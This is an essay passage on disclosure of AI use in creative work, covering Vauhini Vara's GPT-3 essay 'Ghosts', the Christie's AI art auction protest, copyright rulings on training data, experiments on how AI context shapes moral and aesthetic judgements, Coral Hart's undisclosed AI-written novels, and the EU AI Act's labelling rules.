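The American novelist and technology journalist Vauhini Vara published her essay "Ghosts" in *The Believer* on 9 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Unlike Kudan's readers, Vara's can tell which sentences the AI wrote. Vara had never found a way to write about her sister, who had died of cancer years before, so she typed a sentence about the diagnosis into GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and let it continue.

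The essay is nine attempts at the same story. Vara's words are in bold type and the rest is GPT-3's. She explains at the start that she and her editor only added some paragraph breaks to the model's text and shortened a few of the stories, and she warns readers that it contains untruths.

GPT-3 ended the first attempt with Vara's sister cured, writing "She's doing great now," and Vara realised that she would have to tell it about the death. She describes the later attempts in the essay excerpted in RealClearInvestigations' *Confessions of a Viral AI Writer* (2023). The second version included the death but turned Vara into a runner raising money for a cancer charity. Each time, she deleted the model's text, wrote more of the true story herself and asked GPT-3 to take over later in the piece. On the fourth or fifth attempt, its account of grief began to feel truer. Her own part kept growing,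 and she gradually wrote what she had not been able to say, largely because GPT-3 kept getting it wrong.

Vara thinks GPT-3 wrote the best lines in the essay, according to Longreads' *Confessions of a Viral AI Writer* (2023). They follow her account of a trip with her sister to Clarke Beach, near Seattle, where her sister wanted her ashes spread. In the lines GPT-3 added, the sister takes the narrator's hand at a red light, and the narrator says that this is the hand now writing the essay. Thomas Flight's argument that a model has no experience to express applies literally here, since GPT-3 has no hands. The lines still moved people, but they depend heavily on the pages Vara had written before them, and a reader who saw them alone might find them sentimental.

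The essay spread widely, and bereaved readers wrote to tell Vara that it captured what they had felt. *After working, writing with AI, Vara concludes only humans are human* (Northup, 2023) reports that the novelist Alexander Chee chose it for *The Best American Essays 2022*. In *‘Ghosts’ by Vauhini Vara*, a contributor to Personal Anthology calls AI in the arts terrifying, cold and dehumanizing, but admires "Ghosts" because Vara doesn't try to pass off the machine's output as human effort. This reader also thinks that the AI's prose isn't good in any conventional sense, and that the real story is what happens to Vara as she works. As the hidden-authorship explanation predicts, disclosure overcame this reader's strong dislike of AI, and they accepted AI text they considered poor.

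This is only one reader, and Vara's disclosure did much more than a label would. In her reflection for De-Canon, a project that published part of the essay, she says she had decided that anything she published using AI must be partly about what it means that AI can write. Kudan's novel meets the same condition. Both writers needed a machine's voice in the work and used AI to supply it, so the AI text appears where readers expect it. A crime novelist who has a model draft the car chases could disclose it just as honestly, but the disclosure would give readers no artistic reason for using AI. The success of "Ghosts" is therefore weak evidence of how readers would receive an ordinary AI-assisted novel with a notice on its cover.

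Vara's later book, *Searches* (2025), includes "Ghosts" and opens with a transcript in which she nervously asks ChatGPT to discuss her writing. She then shows it sections of the book as she proceeds. Reviewing the book for the New Yorker, Wiener found that the most moving sections were the ones Vara wrote herself. This ordinary critical judgement is a good example of accepting AI work in the sense used here, because Wiener knew which words were whose and could say she preferred the human ones without accusing Vara of anything.

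### The protest against Christie's

Christie's was also open about AI when it began an online sale called "Augmented Intelligence" in February 2025. The sale page advertised "the breadth and quality of AI Art" (Christie's, *Augmented Intelligence*, 2025). Two weeks of bidding brought in $728,784, more than the house had estimated. Of the 34 lots, 28 sold (Brady, *Christie's AI art auction outpaces expectations, bringing in more than $728,000*, 2025). A diptych by Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, musicians who also work with AI, sold for $94,500, above its high estimate (Artdaily, *Augmented Intelligence totals $728,784 at Christie's*, 2025).

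Nicole Sales Giles, who runs digital art sales at Christie's, told Ocula that the results confirmed collectors' recognition of digital artists. The results show at least that some people were willing to pay for pictures they knew were made with AI. But an auction is a narrower test of admiration than a prize, because two bidders are enough to set a high price and some buyers may be hoping to resell at a profit.

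Meanwhile almost 6,500 people had signed an open letter asking Christie's to cancel the sale. Hypebeast's *Christie's Controversial AI Art Auction Surpasses Estimates* quotes their main charge, that many of the works came from models "known to be trained on copyrighted work without a license". They added that the companies behind these models use artists' work, without permission or payment, to build products that compete with those artists. The illustrator Karla Ortiz, who was among the first to sign and is also suing several image-generator companies for copyright infringement, told Michigan Public (2025) that Christie's "just doesn't care about artists".

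The consent objection has two parts. The first is that developers copied artists' pictures without asking or paying, usually by collecting them from the web along with their captions. The second is that they then sold a tool that can produce pictures in the same styles, so artists helped make their own competitor without agreeing to it. The second part overlaps with the livelihood objection, but a person can hold the first without it. An amateur who has never sold a painting might still resent a company for using her pictures without asking.

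Christie's could not answer this objection in a catalogue. Naming the model would identify exactly what the objector opposes, and a more beautiful picture may only show how much the model learned from artists.

### Do artists also learn by copying?

The usual reply is that every artist learns from other people's work without asking. A young painter looks at thousands of pictures, copies some for practice and absorbs a style, and nobody expects her to pay the painters who influenced her. By this argument, a model that does the same without reproducing any particular picture takes nothing that artists own.

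In June 2025, two American judges hearing authors' lawsuits over language models disagreed about whether training a model is like teaching a person to write. William Alsup, who ruled that Anthropic's training of its models on books was lawful, wrote that the authors might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing books. Two days later, in a case against Meta, Vince Chhabria called that comparison inapt, because a person who learns to write from books can't give everyone else a way to produce countless rival books in a fraction of the time.

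Chhabria has the better argument about competition. Chakrabarty and colleagues typically spent $81 on fine-tuning a model to imitate one author, and no student ever learned a style that cheaply and then produced it on demand for anyone who asked. Artists also publish their work knowing that younger artists will study it, and most of them studied older artists' work when they were young. They could not have expected companies to train image generators on it.

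The learning argument does defeat one version of the objection, that taking anything from an artist without permission is theft, because most of art history would then be theft too. Many people still object to who is learning, on what scale and for whose profit, and consider those grounds sufficient.

### Artists who supply their own data

Some artists in the sale had a more direct answer. The most prominent was Refik Anadol, whose *Machine Hallucinations – ISS Dreams – A* came from a model trained on 1.2 million pictures taken from the International Space Station. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he said the pictures are in public NASA collections that artists have used for decades. He blamed the criticism on lazy critics and "doomsday hysteria".

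ANU School of Cybernetics' *Wonder and Outrage at AI Art Auction* (2025) describes another case, Sougwen Chung's *Study 33*. Chung wore a headset that recorded her brain activity while a camera system tracked her movements, and the data guided a painting robot. The complaint applies even less to the pictures of Harold Cohen, who died in 2016. He spent decades writing AARON, a drawing program that followed rules he gave it and did not learn from anyone's pictures.

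These works escape the consent objection if their makers' accounts are complete. They may not be, because "trained on my own data" can mean two things. An artist may train a model from scratch using only her own pictures, which takes a great many of them. Or she may fine-tune a commercial model, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and then the system still relies on everything its developer trained it on. Her thousand drawings steer it towards her style, but its ability to draw a face comes from the earlier training. A buyer who cares about consent would have to ask which kind of model an artist used and where its original training data came from.

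The letter objected to "many" of the works but asked Christie's to cancel the entire auction, including Cohen's rule-based drawings. Someone who sees AI as a contaminant might want that, since even the unobjectionable works were in the same sale as the others. A simpler explanation is that the signatories objected to a major auction house promoting AI art, and that a demand to cancel is easier to sign than a list of lots to withdraw.

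Training a model on one's own work also does less to win over audiences than artists might hope. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (2026) tested how people judge pictures from a model trained on the user's past work. Participants gave the user more credit than they did with a general model, but they did not like the pictures more and were no more willing to call them true art. Their reservations about AI art were evidently not only about where the training data came from.

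### What the law allows

In June 2025, Alsup held that training on books was fair use, the American copyright exception that allows some copying without permission, but that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over those copies. The same month, Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence that its model would damage the market for their books, but he suggested that better-prepared plaintiffs would often win. Both cases concerned text, so they left open how courts would treat image generators such as those in Ortiz's lawsuit.

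Other countries have written copyright exceptions into their statutes. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has opted out. Japan, Kudan's home country, is more permissive, and since 2019 has allowed copying for data analysis unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Major Japanese newspapers nonetheless announced in August 2025 that they were suing a US AI company (Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya, 2026, in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*).

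A court ruling in favour of an AI company doesn't settle the artists' complaint, though people who defend AI art sometimes treat it as if it does. The court decides whether the company needed permission, while the artists object that it never asked, so they could lose a lawsuit and still have a fair grievance. A law requiring licences, which the letter's wording implies there should be, would meet that objection more fully than an opt-out. An opt-out leaves each artist to find out about the training and object, and it can't easily be applied to a model already trained on her pictures.

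### Does knowing more make people object more?

Most people who look at an AI picture know very little about training data. The neuroaesthetics researcher Ionela Bara ran three experiments with Richard Ramsey and Emily Cross to test whether learning about it changes people's judgement. She describes the experiments, each with 100 participants, in Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* (2026).

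In the first, participants looked at 40 landscapes and portraits that the researchers had generated with DALL-E 3 in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half the participants also read an explanation of about 70 words, which said that an AI algorithm had made the image after learning from a large dataset of art images and descriptions, such as the artist's name, and that it could produce new images from prompts. Everyone rated how acceptable it was to use AI to make such art, to earn money or prestige from it and to call it art in the conventional sense. They also rated how much they liked the pictures.

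The people who had read the explanation found the pictures less morally acceptable, especially when someone stood to gain money or acclaim. The explanation doesn't mention copyright, consent or payment, so any participants who were bothered by the dataset thought of that objection themselves. But it also describes how little the user has to do, and some participants may have thought it wrong to take prestige for typing a prompt. A version that said the artists had agreed and been paid would separate these two reactions.

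Accounts of the study conflict over whether the explanation also made the pictures less attractive. Bara writes in the magazine that their aesthetic appeal did not change, and takes this to mean that people were thinking about ethics, not beauty. But the abstract of the journal article, *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, reports that participants who got the information found the pictures both less acceptable and less appealing, for example where money or the status of art was at stake. *Investigating the Role of AI-Generated Art in Shaping Moral and Aesthetic Judgments*, an earlier conference abstract by Bara, Ramsey and Cross, also reports a drop in aesthetic appeal. If the magazine is right, people can object to how a picture was made and still like it just as much. If the abstracts are right, the moral objection also makes the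 picture less appealing to them, and some of what critics call ugliness may start as disapproval. All three accounts report the moral result, so it is safer to rely on.

In the second experiment, participants were told that some of the AI pictures had been exhibited, sold or praised. This didn't make the pictures more acceptable to people who had learned how the system worked. The result fits the Christie's sale, where the prices didn't soften the protest.

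The third tested snap reactions. Participants who had received no explanation saw AI-made and human-made Impressionist paintings, and had to respond quickly when a picture matched a pair of labels such as "AI art" and "good". If people automatically think of AI art as bad, they should find the task easier when "AI art" is paired with "bad" than with "good". The researchers found no reliable difference. Bara concludes that people learn moral resistance to AI art over time.

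That goes further than the experiments do. They didn't follow anyone over time, and a test on 100 people could miss a modest bias. The magazine's headline also suggests a comparison between experts and novices, but the study compared people who had just read a paragraph with people who hadn't. The results do count against the expectation that openness will calm the dispute. Bara recommends that artists share their models, data and prompts because it may build credibility, though she admits it may also bring criticism. Her own first experiment suggests that fuller disclosure can make people object more, at least when it reveals a training set used without asking permission.

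### The complaints that remained

Vara's bold type removed any suspicion of deception, and Kudan's remark removed most of it. The Akutagawa judges, and the readers who wrote to Vara about their own dead, found the writing too skilled to dismiss as bad art. Fairness to other writers remained a concern in Kudan's case. People still objected to the Christie's auction over consent and the fear that AI will take artists' work, and the letter's central charge was not about deception or ugliness.

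It is odd, then, that "Ghosts" attracted much less anger than the auction. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a huge collection of web pages and books without asking most of the people who wrote them, so anyone who objects to unlicensed training has the same reason to object to Vara's essay as to the auction. One explanation is that few readers in 2021 had used a language model or wondered what it was trained on, which would fit Bara's findings. But people who now know all about the training data still admire the essay. They may be weighing the wrong against the value of what Vara wrote, or they may mind less when a grieving writer uses such a model than when an auction house sells its pictures.

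The second possibility would mean that consent is rarely the whole objection, even for people who put it first. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, drawing on the psychology of art, similarly argues that appropriation, lost jobs and unclear copyright are central to the public response but don't fully explain it. A developer could test this by paying every artist in its training set and saying so. Some of the letter's signatories would presumably drop their objection, though Brandon Sanderson has already said that he would not.

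## Coral Hart's 370 novels: why authors hide AI use

Rie Kudan and Vauhini Vara told people they had used AI, but Coral Hart, a South African writer who has used it to produce about 370 novels, advises other authors not to disclose their use unless the law requires it. She told the Guardian this in November 2026, according to extracts in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026).

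The cancelled books and withdrawn prizes became news only because people suspected or exposed AI use. Hart's novels add a case where most readers presumably don't know that a model wrote the book, because she publishes under 21 pen names and keeps the current ones secret.

### How she works and what she earns

Hart had worked in publishing for 14 years and written several dozen books before she began using AI in early 2025, according to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026). Her books count as AI-generated, but she chooses the concept, style, characters and outline of each chapter. Her system then drafts the whole book in one sequence and edits it, checking for dropped plots and characters whose eyes have changed colour. A human proofreader removes any remaining "AI tells" and does some rewriting.

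Many of the novels are romances aimed at particular groups of readers. Hart says Amazon's recommendation system favours authors who publish at least once a month, and that she knows of writers who employ more than a dozen ghostwriters to keep up. She has averaged about four books a week.

Hart's income is hard to establish because the figures come mostly from her and don't fit together well. According to a New York Times report quoted by the copyright blogger Currier, she sold around 50,000 copies of more than 200 novels in 2025, roughly 250 copies each. By October 2026 she estimated that she had sold over a million books and earned more than $1 million that year. A few weeks later, the Guardian reported her earnings from the AI novels as "high six figures". The million copies may include books from her earlier career. Hart trains other authors and is about to launch AI writing software,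 so she has a commercial reason to make the method look profitable.

### Her case for silence

Hart's main reason for secrecy is how people treat authors who disclose their AI use. She told the Guardian that they get death threats and insults and are "ousted". She says she has received several death threats and tens of thousands of hate messages herself. She also argues that nobody asked about her creative process in her first 16 years as a writer.

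The threats are a good reason for authors to hide their identity, but a weaker reason to hide their use of AI. Coral Hart is a pseudonym, and she already gives interviews under that name as an AI author. She could put an AI notice on her other books without revealing her real name. The notice might still bring abuse to those pen names, but it would also put off buyers. The Times reported that she stays silent because of the stigma around AI.

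Readers rarely ask novelists how they work, usually because they have assumed that a person wrote the book. But most readers surveyed by YouGov wanted to know about AI use at any stage, even outlining or copy editing, according to Black Château Enterprises.

Hart also defends the quality of her books, saying that readers return rubbish ones and that hers are selling. Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, pays authors for each page read, so she would gain little from novels that people abandon after a chapter. This fairly answers the claim that nobody could enjoy an AI novel. But a writer who can produce a book in hours can make money even if each one sells poorly, so her total sales are weak evidence of how good any one book is.

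In The Straits Times, she also points out that critics praised Thélyson Orélien's novel before the accusations. She asks whether people who turn on a book only after seeing an AI label dislike the book or just dislike AI. Many of them probably do just dislike AI, and that is a coherent objection. A vegetarian who enjoys a soup can still object after learning that it contains beef stock.

### Her critics' reply

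The website Aftermath argues that people who work as Hart does have decided that their fiction is "content", and that the best way to profit from it is to produce a lot of it or sell courses on producing it. It also cites two critics in the New York Times report. One said she would never knowingly pick up a book written by AI. The other, an author whose work Anthropic had used in training, said a flood of AI books makes human authors harder to find.

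The first critic's word "knowingly" matters because she might already have read one of Hart's novels and liked it. Elizabeth Ann West, who co-founded a publishing house that sells only AI-generated novels, told the Times, "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine," according to The Decoder. West's company nonetheless puts a disclaimer on its books' Amazon pages. If she is right about sales, taste can't be what keeps those buyers away from labelled AI novels, since they like the prose well enough when they don't know AI wrote it.

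The complaint about flooding would apply even if every AI novel were labelled, since labelled books still take up places in search results. Labelling also wouldn't resolve the objection about consent, which the Guardian's article says caused some of the anger.

### How many authors keep quiet

Hart publishes an unusual number of novels, but many other authors who use AI also don't tell their readers. In spring 2025, the book recommendation service BookBub surveyed 1,229 authors, most of them self-published and many of them romance writers. About 45% used generative AI, and 74% of those, or a third of all respondents, did not tell their readers.

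Most of that third may not be presenting AI writing as their own. Among the authors who used AI, 81% used it for research, and others used it for advertisements or schedules. One said there was nothing to disclose because "I don't use it to write." Another thought readers didn't need to hear about AI any more than about the author's craft books or proofreaders. Slashdot reported that roughly a third of the authors used AI specifically for plotting, outlining or writing, and most of them didn't tell readers either.

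The respondents volunteered, so they may not represent authors in general. A University of Cambridge survey of 258 published British novelists found that about a third used AI, mainly for tasks they did not consider creative.

Even anonymous surveys depend on what authors admit. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, examined the books themselves. They randomly sampled 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, excluding titles with almost no sales. They ran every chapter of the complete texts through Pangram, an AI detector that divides a text into short passages and labels each one. They then matched the results to daily sales figures from a large publisher.

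| Share of the text that Pangram flagged | Share of books | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 11.3% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report that none of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. If that's right, about one in five contained a substantial amount of it that readers weren't told about.

That estimate has weaknesses. The researchers counted every stretch that Pangram did not label "Human Written", so a passage a writer had polished with AI could count the same as one a model had written. They also don't explain in the main text how they checked for disclosure. As West's company shows, some AI novels do carry notices, though the sample may not have included any.

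False alarms matter most in the middle row, because one flagged stretch is enough to put a book there. Pangram reports that it wrongly flags 0.04% of human texts. If each of a novel's 200 stretches had that chance of a false flag, about 8% of wholly human novels would get at least one. Such rare errors would hardly ever push a human novel past 25%. Errors from missed AI text could be larger, since text from a fine-tuned model can get past Pangram. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites a higher estimate, that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. It warns that such figures depend on detectors whose accuracy varies with how the writer produced the text.

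### What the hidden books sold

On average, a book with substantial AI text earned about half as much in its first three months as a book with none. Buyers saw no notice of AI use, so a disclosure penalty can't explain the difference. The books may have been worse, which would support the taste explanation, or their authors may have spent less on advertising or had fewer loyal readers.

Some of them sold very well, though. The most successful sold 80,431 copies in a year and earned $643,000. Hart's 200 novels reportedly sold fewer copies than that combined in 2025. Books with substantial AI text made up almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 and about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

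The study gives some support to the complaint about flooding. Revenue per book was lower for books released in 2025 than for those released in 2023 in six of eight genre groups. Among books with no AI text, it was lower in seven. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI text arrived latest and was least common, and where revenue per human-written book rose by 35%. One would expect this pattern if AI books were taking sales from human ones, but genres differ in many other ways, and Chakrabarty and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause.

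Their most dramatic comparison is that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew about 9-fold. This needs more caution because the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it started with very few titles and was bound to grow quickly.

### Trust after disclosure and after exposure

Hart thinks disclosing AI use hurts an author more than staying silent. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, all of which found that people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. In the fiction experiments, disclosure lowered ratings of a work, whereas in these it lowered trust in the person or company behind it.

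*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes research with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust still fell when the two researchers tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it.

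Only some of the tasks were creative. In *I Use AI at Work*, an article for the Mexican business school EGADE, Schilke and Reimann give making advertisements and graphic design as examples. The other tasks included routine emails, job applications and estimating tax refunds. A client depends on a designer to meet a brief and a deadline, while a romance reader depends on the author for little more than entertainment. The loss of trust may therefore matter less for novels, though it may still affect whether the reader buys the next one.

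Schilke told Ober that trust drops further when somebody else exposes the AI use, with a detector or otherwise, than when the person discloses it, and called exposure "the worst possible outcome". This supports the hidden-authorship explanation. But people also lost trust in those who disclosed their AI use, so concealment was only part of what bothered them.

Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), examined why disclosure reduces trust. People who learned about the AI use thought the person's way of working was less typical, less committed and less authentic, and these impressions together accounted for the loss of trust. The first impression could improve over time as AI use becomes more common. The other two seem harder to change because they concern how much of the work came from the author.

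### When hiding pays

A writer might still stay silent if they expect to lose less by hiding AI use than by disclosing it. Suppose a writer who discloses loses an amount *d*, while one who hides it loses *e* if exposed and nothing otherwise. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the average loss from hiding is *p* × *e*, so hiding is the better bet when *p* × *e* is less than *d*. The amounts in the table are invented.

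| Book | *d* | *e* | *p* | *p* × *e* | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance under a spare pen name | $1,000 | $2,000 | 5% | $100 | Hide |
| The same romance, when exposure is likely | $1,000 | $2,000 | 60% | $1,200 | Disclose |
| First novel with a large advance | $50,000 | $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 | Hide |
| The same novel, after detectors improve | $50,000 | $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 | Disclose |
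| The same novel, if publishers refuse all AI text | $400,000 | $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 | Hide |

The two choices have the same expected loss when *p* equals *d* divided by *e*. That is a 50% chance of exposure for the romance but only 10% for the first novel, because its author has much more to lose.

In the last row, publishers ban AI, and an author who discloses using it loses most of the deal. Hiding it therefore pays better unless the chance of exposure is above 80%. A ban may persuade some writers not to use AI at all, which this calculation leaves out. But a writer who has already used it loses much more by disclosing it under a ban.

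Pen names also protect a writer who publishes a lot. Suppose each of Hart's 370 books had an independent 1% chance of exposure. The chance that at least one would be exposed is then about 98%. If all the books carried one name, that exposure would damage everything she had published. With the books split evenly across 21 names, each name would have only about a one-in-six chance of exposure.

Careless editing can make exposure much more likely. 404 Media's *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In their Novels* reports that readers of a fantasy romance found a statement, in the middle of a love scene, that the passage now had more of another novelist's style. It looked like a chatbot's reply that nobody had deleted. Hart's human proofreader reduces this risk, which is another advantage for authors who take care to hide their use of AI.

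The sum also leaves out honesty. A reader who would have refused an AI novel has paid for something she didn't want, even if she never finds out. The author's costs don't include her loss or the harm to writers who used no AI and now have to prove it. A writer may also think deceiving readers is wrong whatever it saves, or may dread a public scandal far more than the average reflects.

### What Amazon asks and what readers see

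Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, requires authors to report AI-generated content when they publish a book, and Entangled Text noted in November 2026 that the rule still applied. It covers text, images and translations that an AI tool created, even if the author edited them heavily. Authors don't have to report AI-assisted work, such as a chapter they wrote themselves and corrected with a model. AI Apps for Authors' *AI Disclosure*, a guide for writers, says most publishing policies make a similar distinction.

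The author's answer to Amazon doesn't appear on the book's sales page. Shoppers see a notice only if the publisher adds one to the description, as West's company does. Hart can therefore follow both Amazon's rule and her own advice. She told AFP, in an interview published by The Straits Times, that she mentions AI only when a sales platform requires it.

A private report does an honest author little harm, so telling the truth is easier than it was under the Nebula Awards' first rule. But it doesn't help readers who want to choose books based on whether AI was used. Amazon could print the answers on its product pages, but authors who expected that would have more reason to lie.

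Amazon also limits how many books one person can publish, to ten a week according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Hart could more than double her output and still stay within that limit.

### The European Union's AI Act

Hart says she would change her advice if disclosure became a legal requirement. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires disclosure for some AI material, but it hardly affects novels. Under the Act's timetable, the article has applied since 2 August 2026.

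People and companies that use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, they only have to disclose that it exists, in a way that doesn't spoil people's enjoyment of the work. Ghostwriter's track imitating the voices of Drake and The Weeknd would probably need such a notice, and a line in the credits might be enough.

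The duty applies only to text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. Even then, the publisher does not have to include a notice if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The duty does not cover romance novels, and a publisher who had properly edited an AI-written book about an election could probably rely on the exception.

Another part of Article 50 could affect novelists indirectly, because it requires companies that provide generative models to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving existing systems more time to comply. A mark stored in a file's metadata disappears when someone copies the words into a new document. A pattern in the choice of words could survive copying, though heavy rewriting would weaken it. If such marks became common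 and publishers could read them, novelists who hide their AI use would be more likely to be exposed, even though no law required them to disclose it.

### How labels help the books without them

A rule requiring authors to disclose AI use would face another problem. If some novels carry an AI notice, readers will tend to assume that the others are human-made, and that assumption is sound only if nearly everyone who uses AI discloses it.

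BookBub's figures suggest that out of 100 authors, about 45 use AI and 12 of those tell their readers. The other 33 look the same to readers as the 55 who don't use it. About 38% of the 88 authors who say nothing therefore use AI, compared with 45% of all authors, so an author's silence is only weak evidence of human work. Many of the authors who don't disclose their AI use, however, use it only for research or marketing.

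The 12 who disclose would risk lower ratings and less trust. Schilke and Reimann warn that this loss of trust can encourage people to hide their AI use and penalise those who follow the rules, even when their work is just as good. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that not disclosing AI use may give AI books an advantage on Amazon, but say they have no data to test this.

Shorter notices might reduce the penalty. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested AI disclosures on news articles and found that a one-line notice left trust and subscriptions about the same as no notice, while a detailed one lowered both. Yet around two-thirds of the participants preferred the detailed version. Fiction readers may react differently, since even a brief AI label lowered story ratings in Raj and colleagues' experiments.

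If nine in ten of BookBub's AI users told their readers, only about 8% of the authors who disclosed nothing would be using AI, and readers could reasonably trust unlabelled books. That trust would also make hiding AI use more rewarding for the few who still did it, so a labelling rule would need some way to catch them. The detectors that could do this would sometimes flag authors who hadn't used AI.
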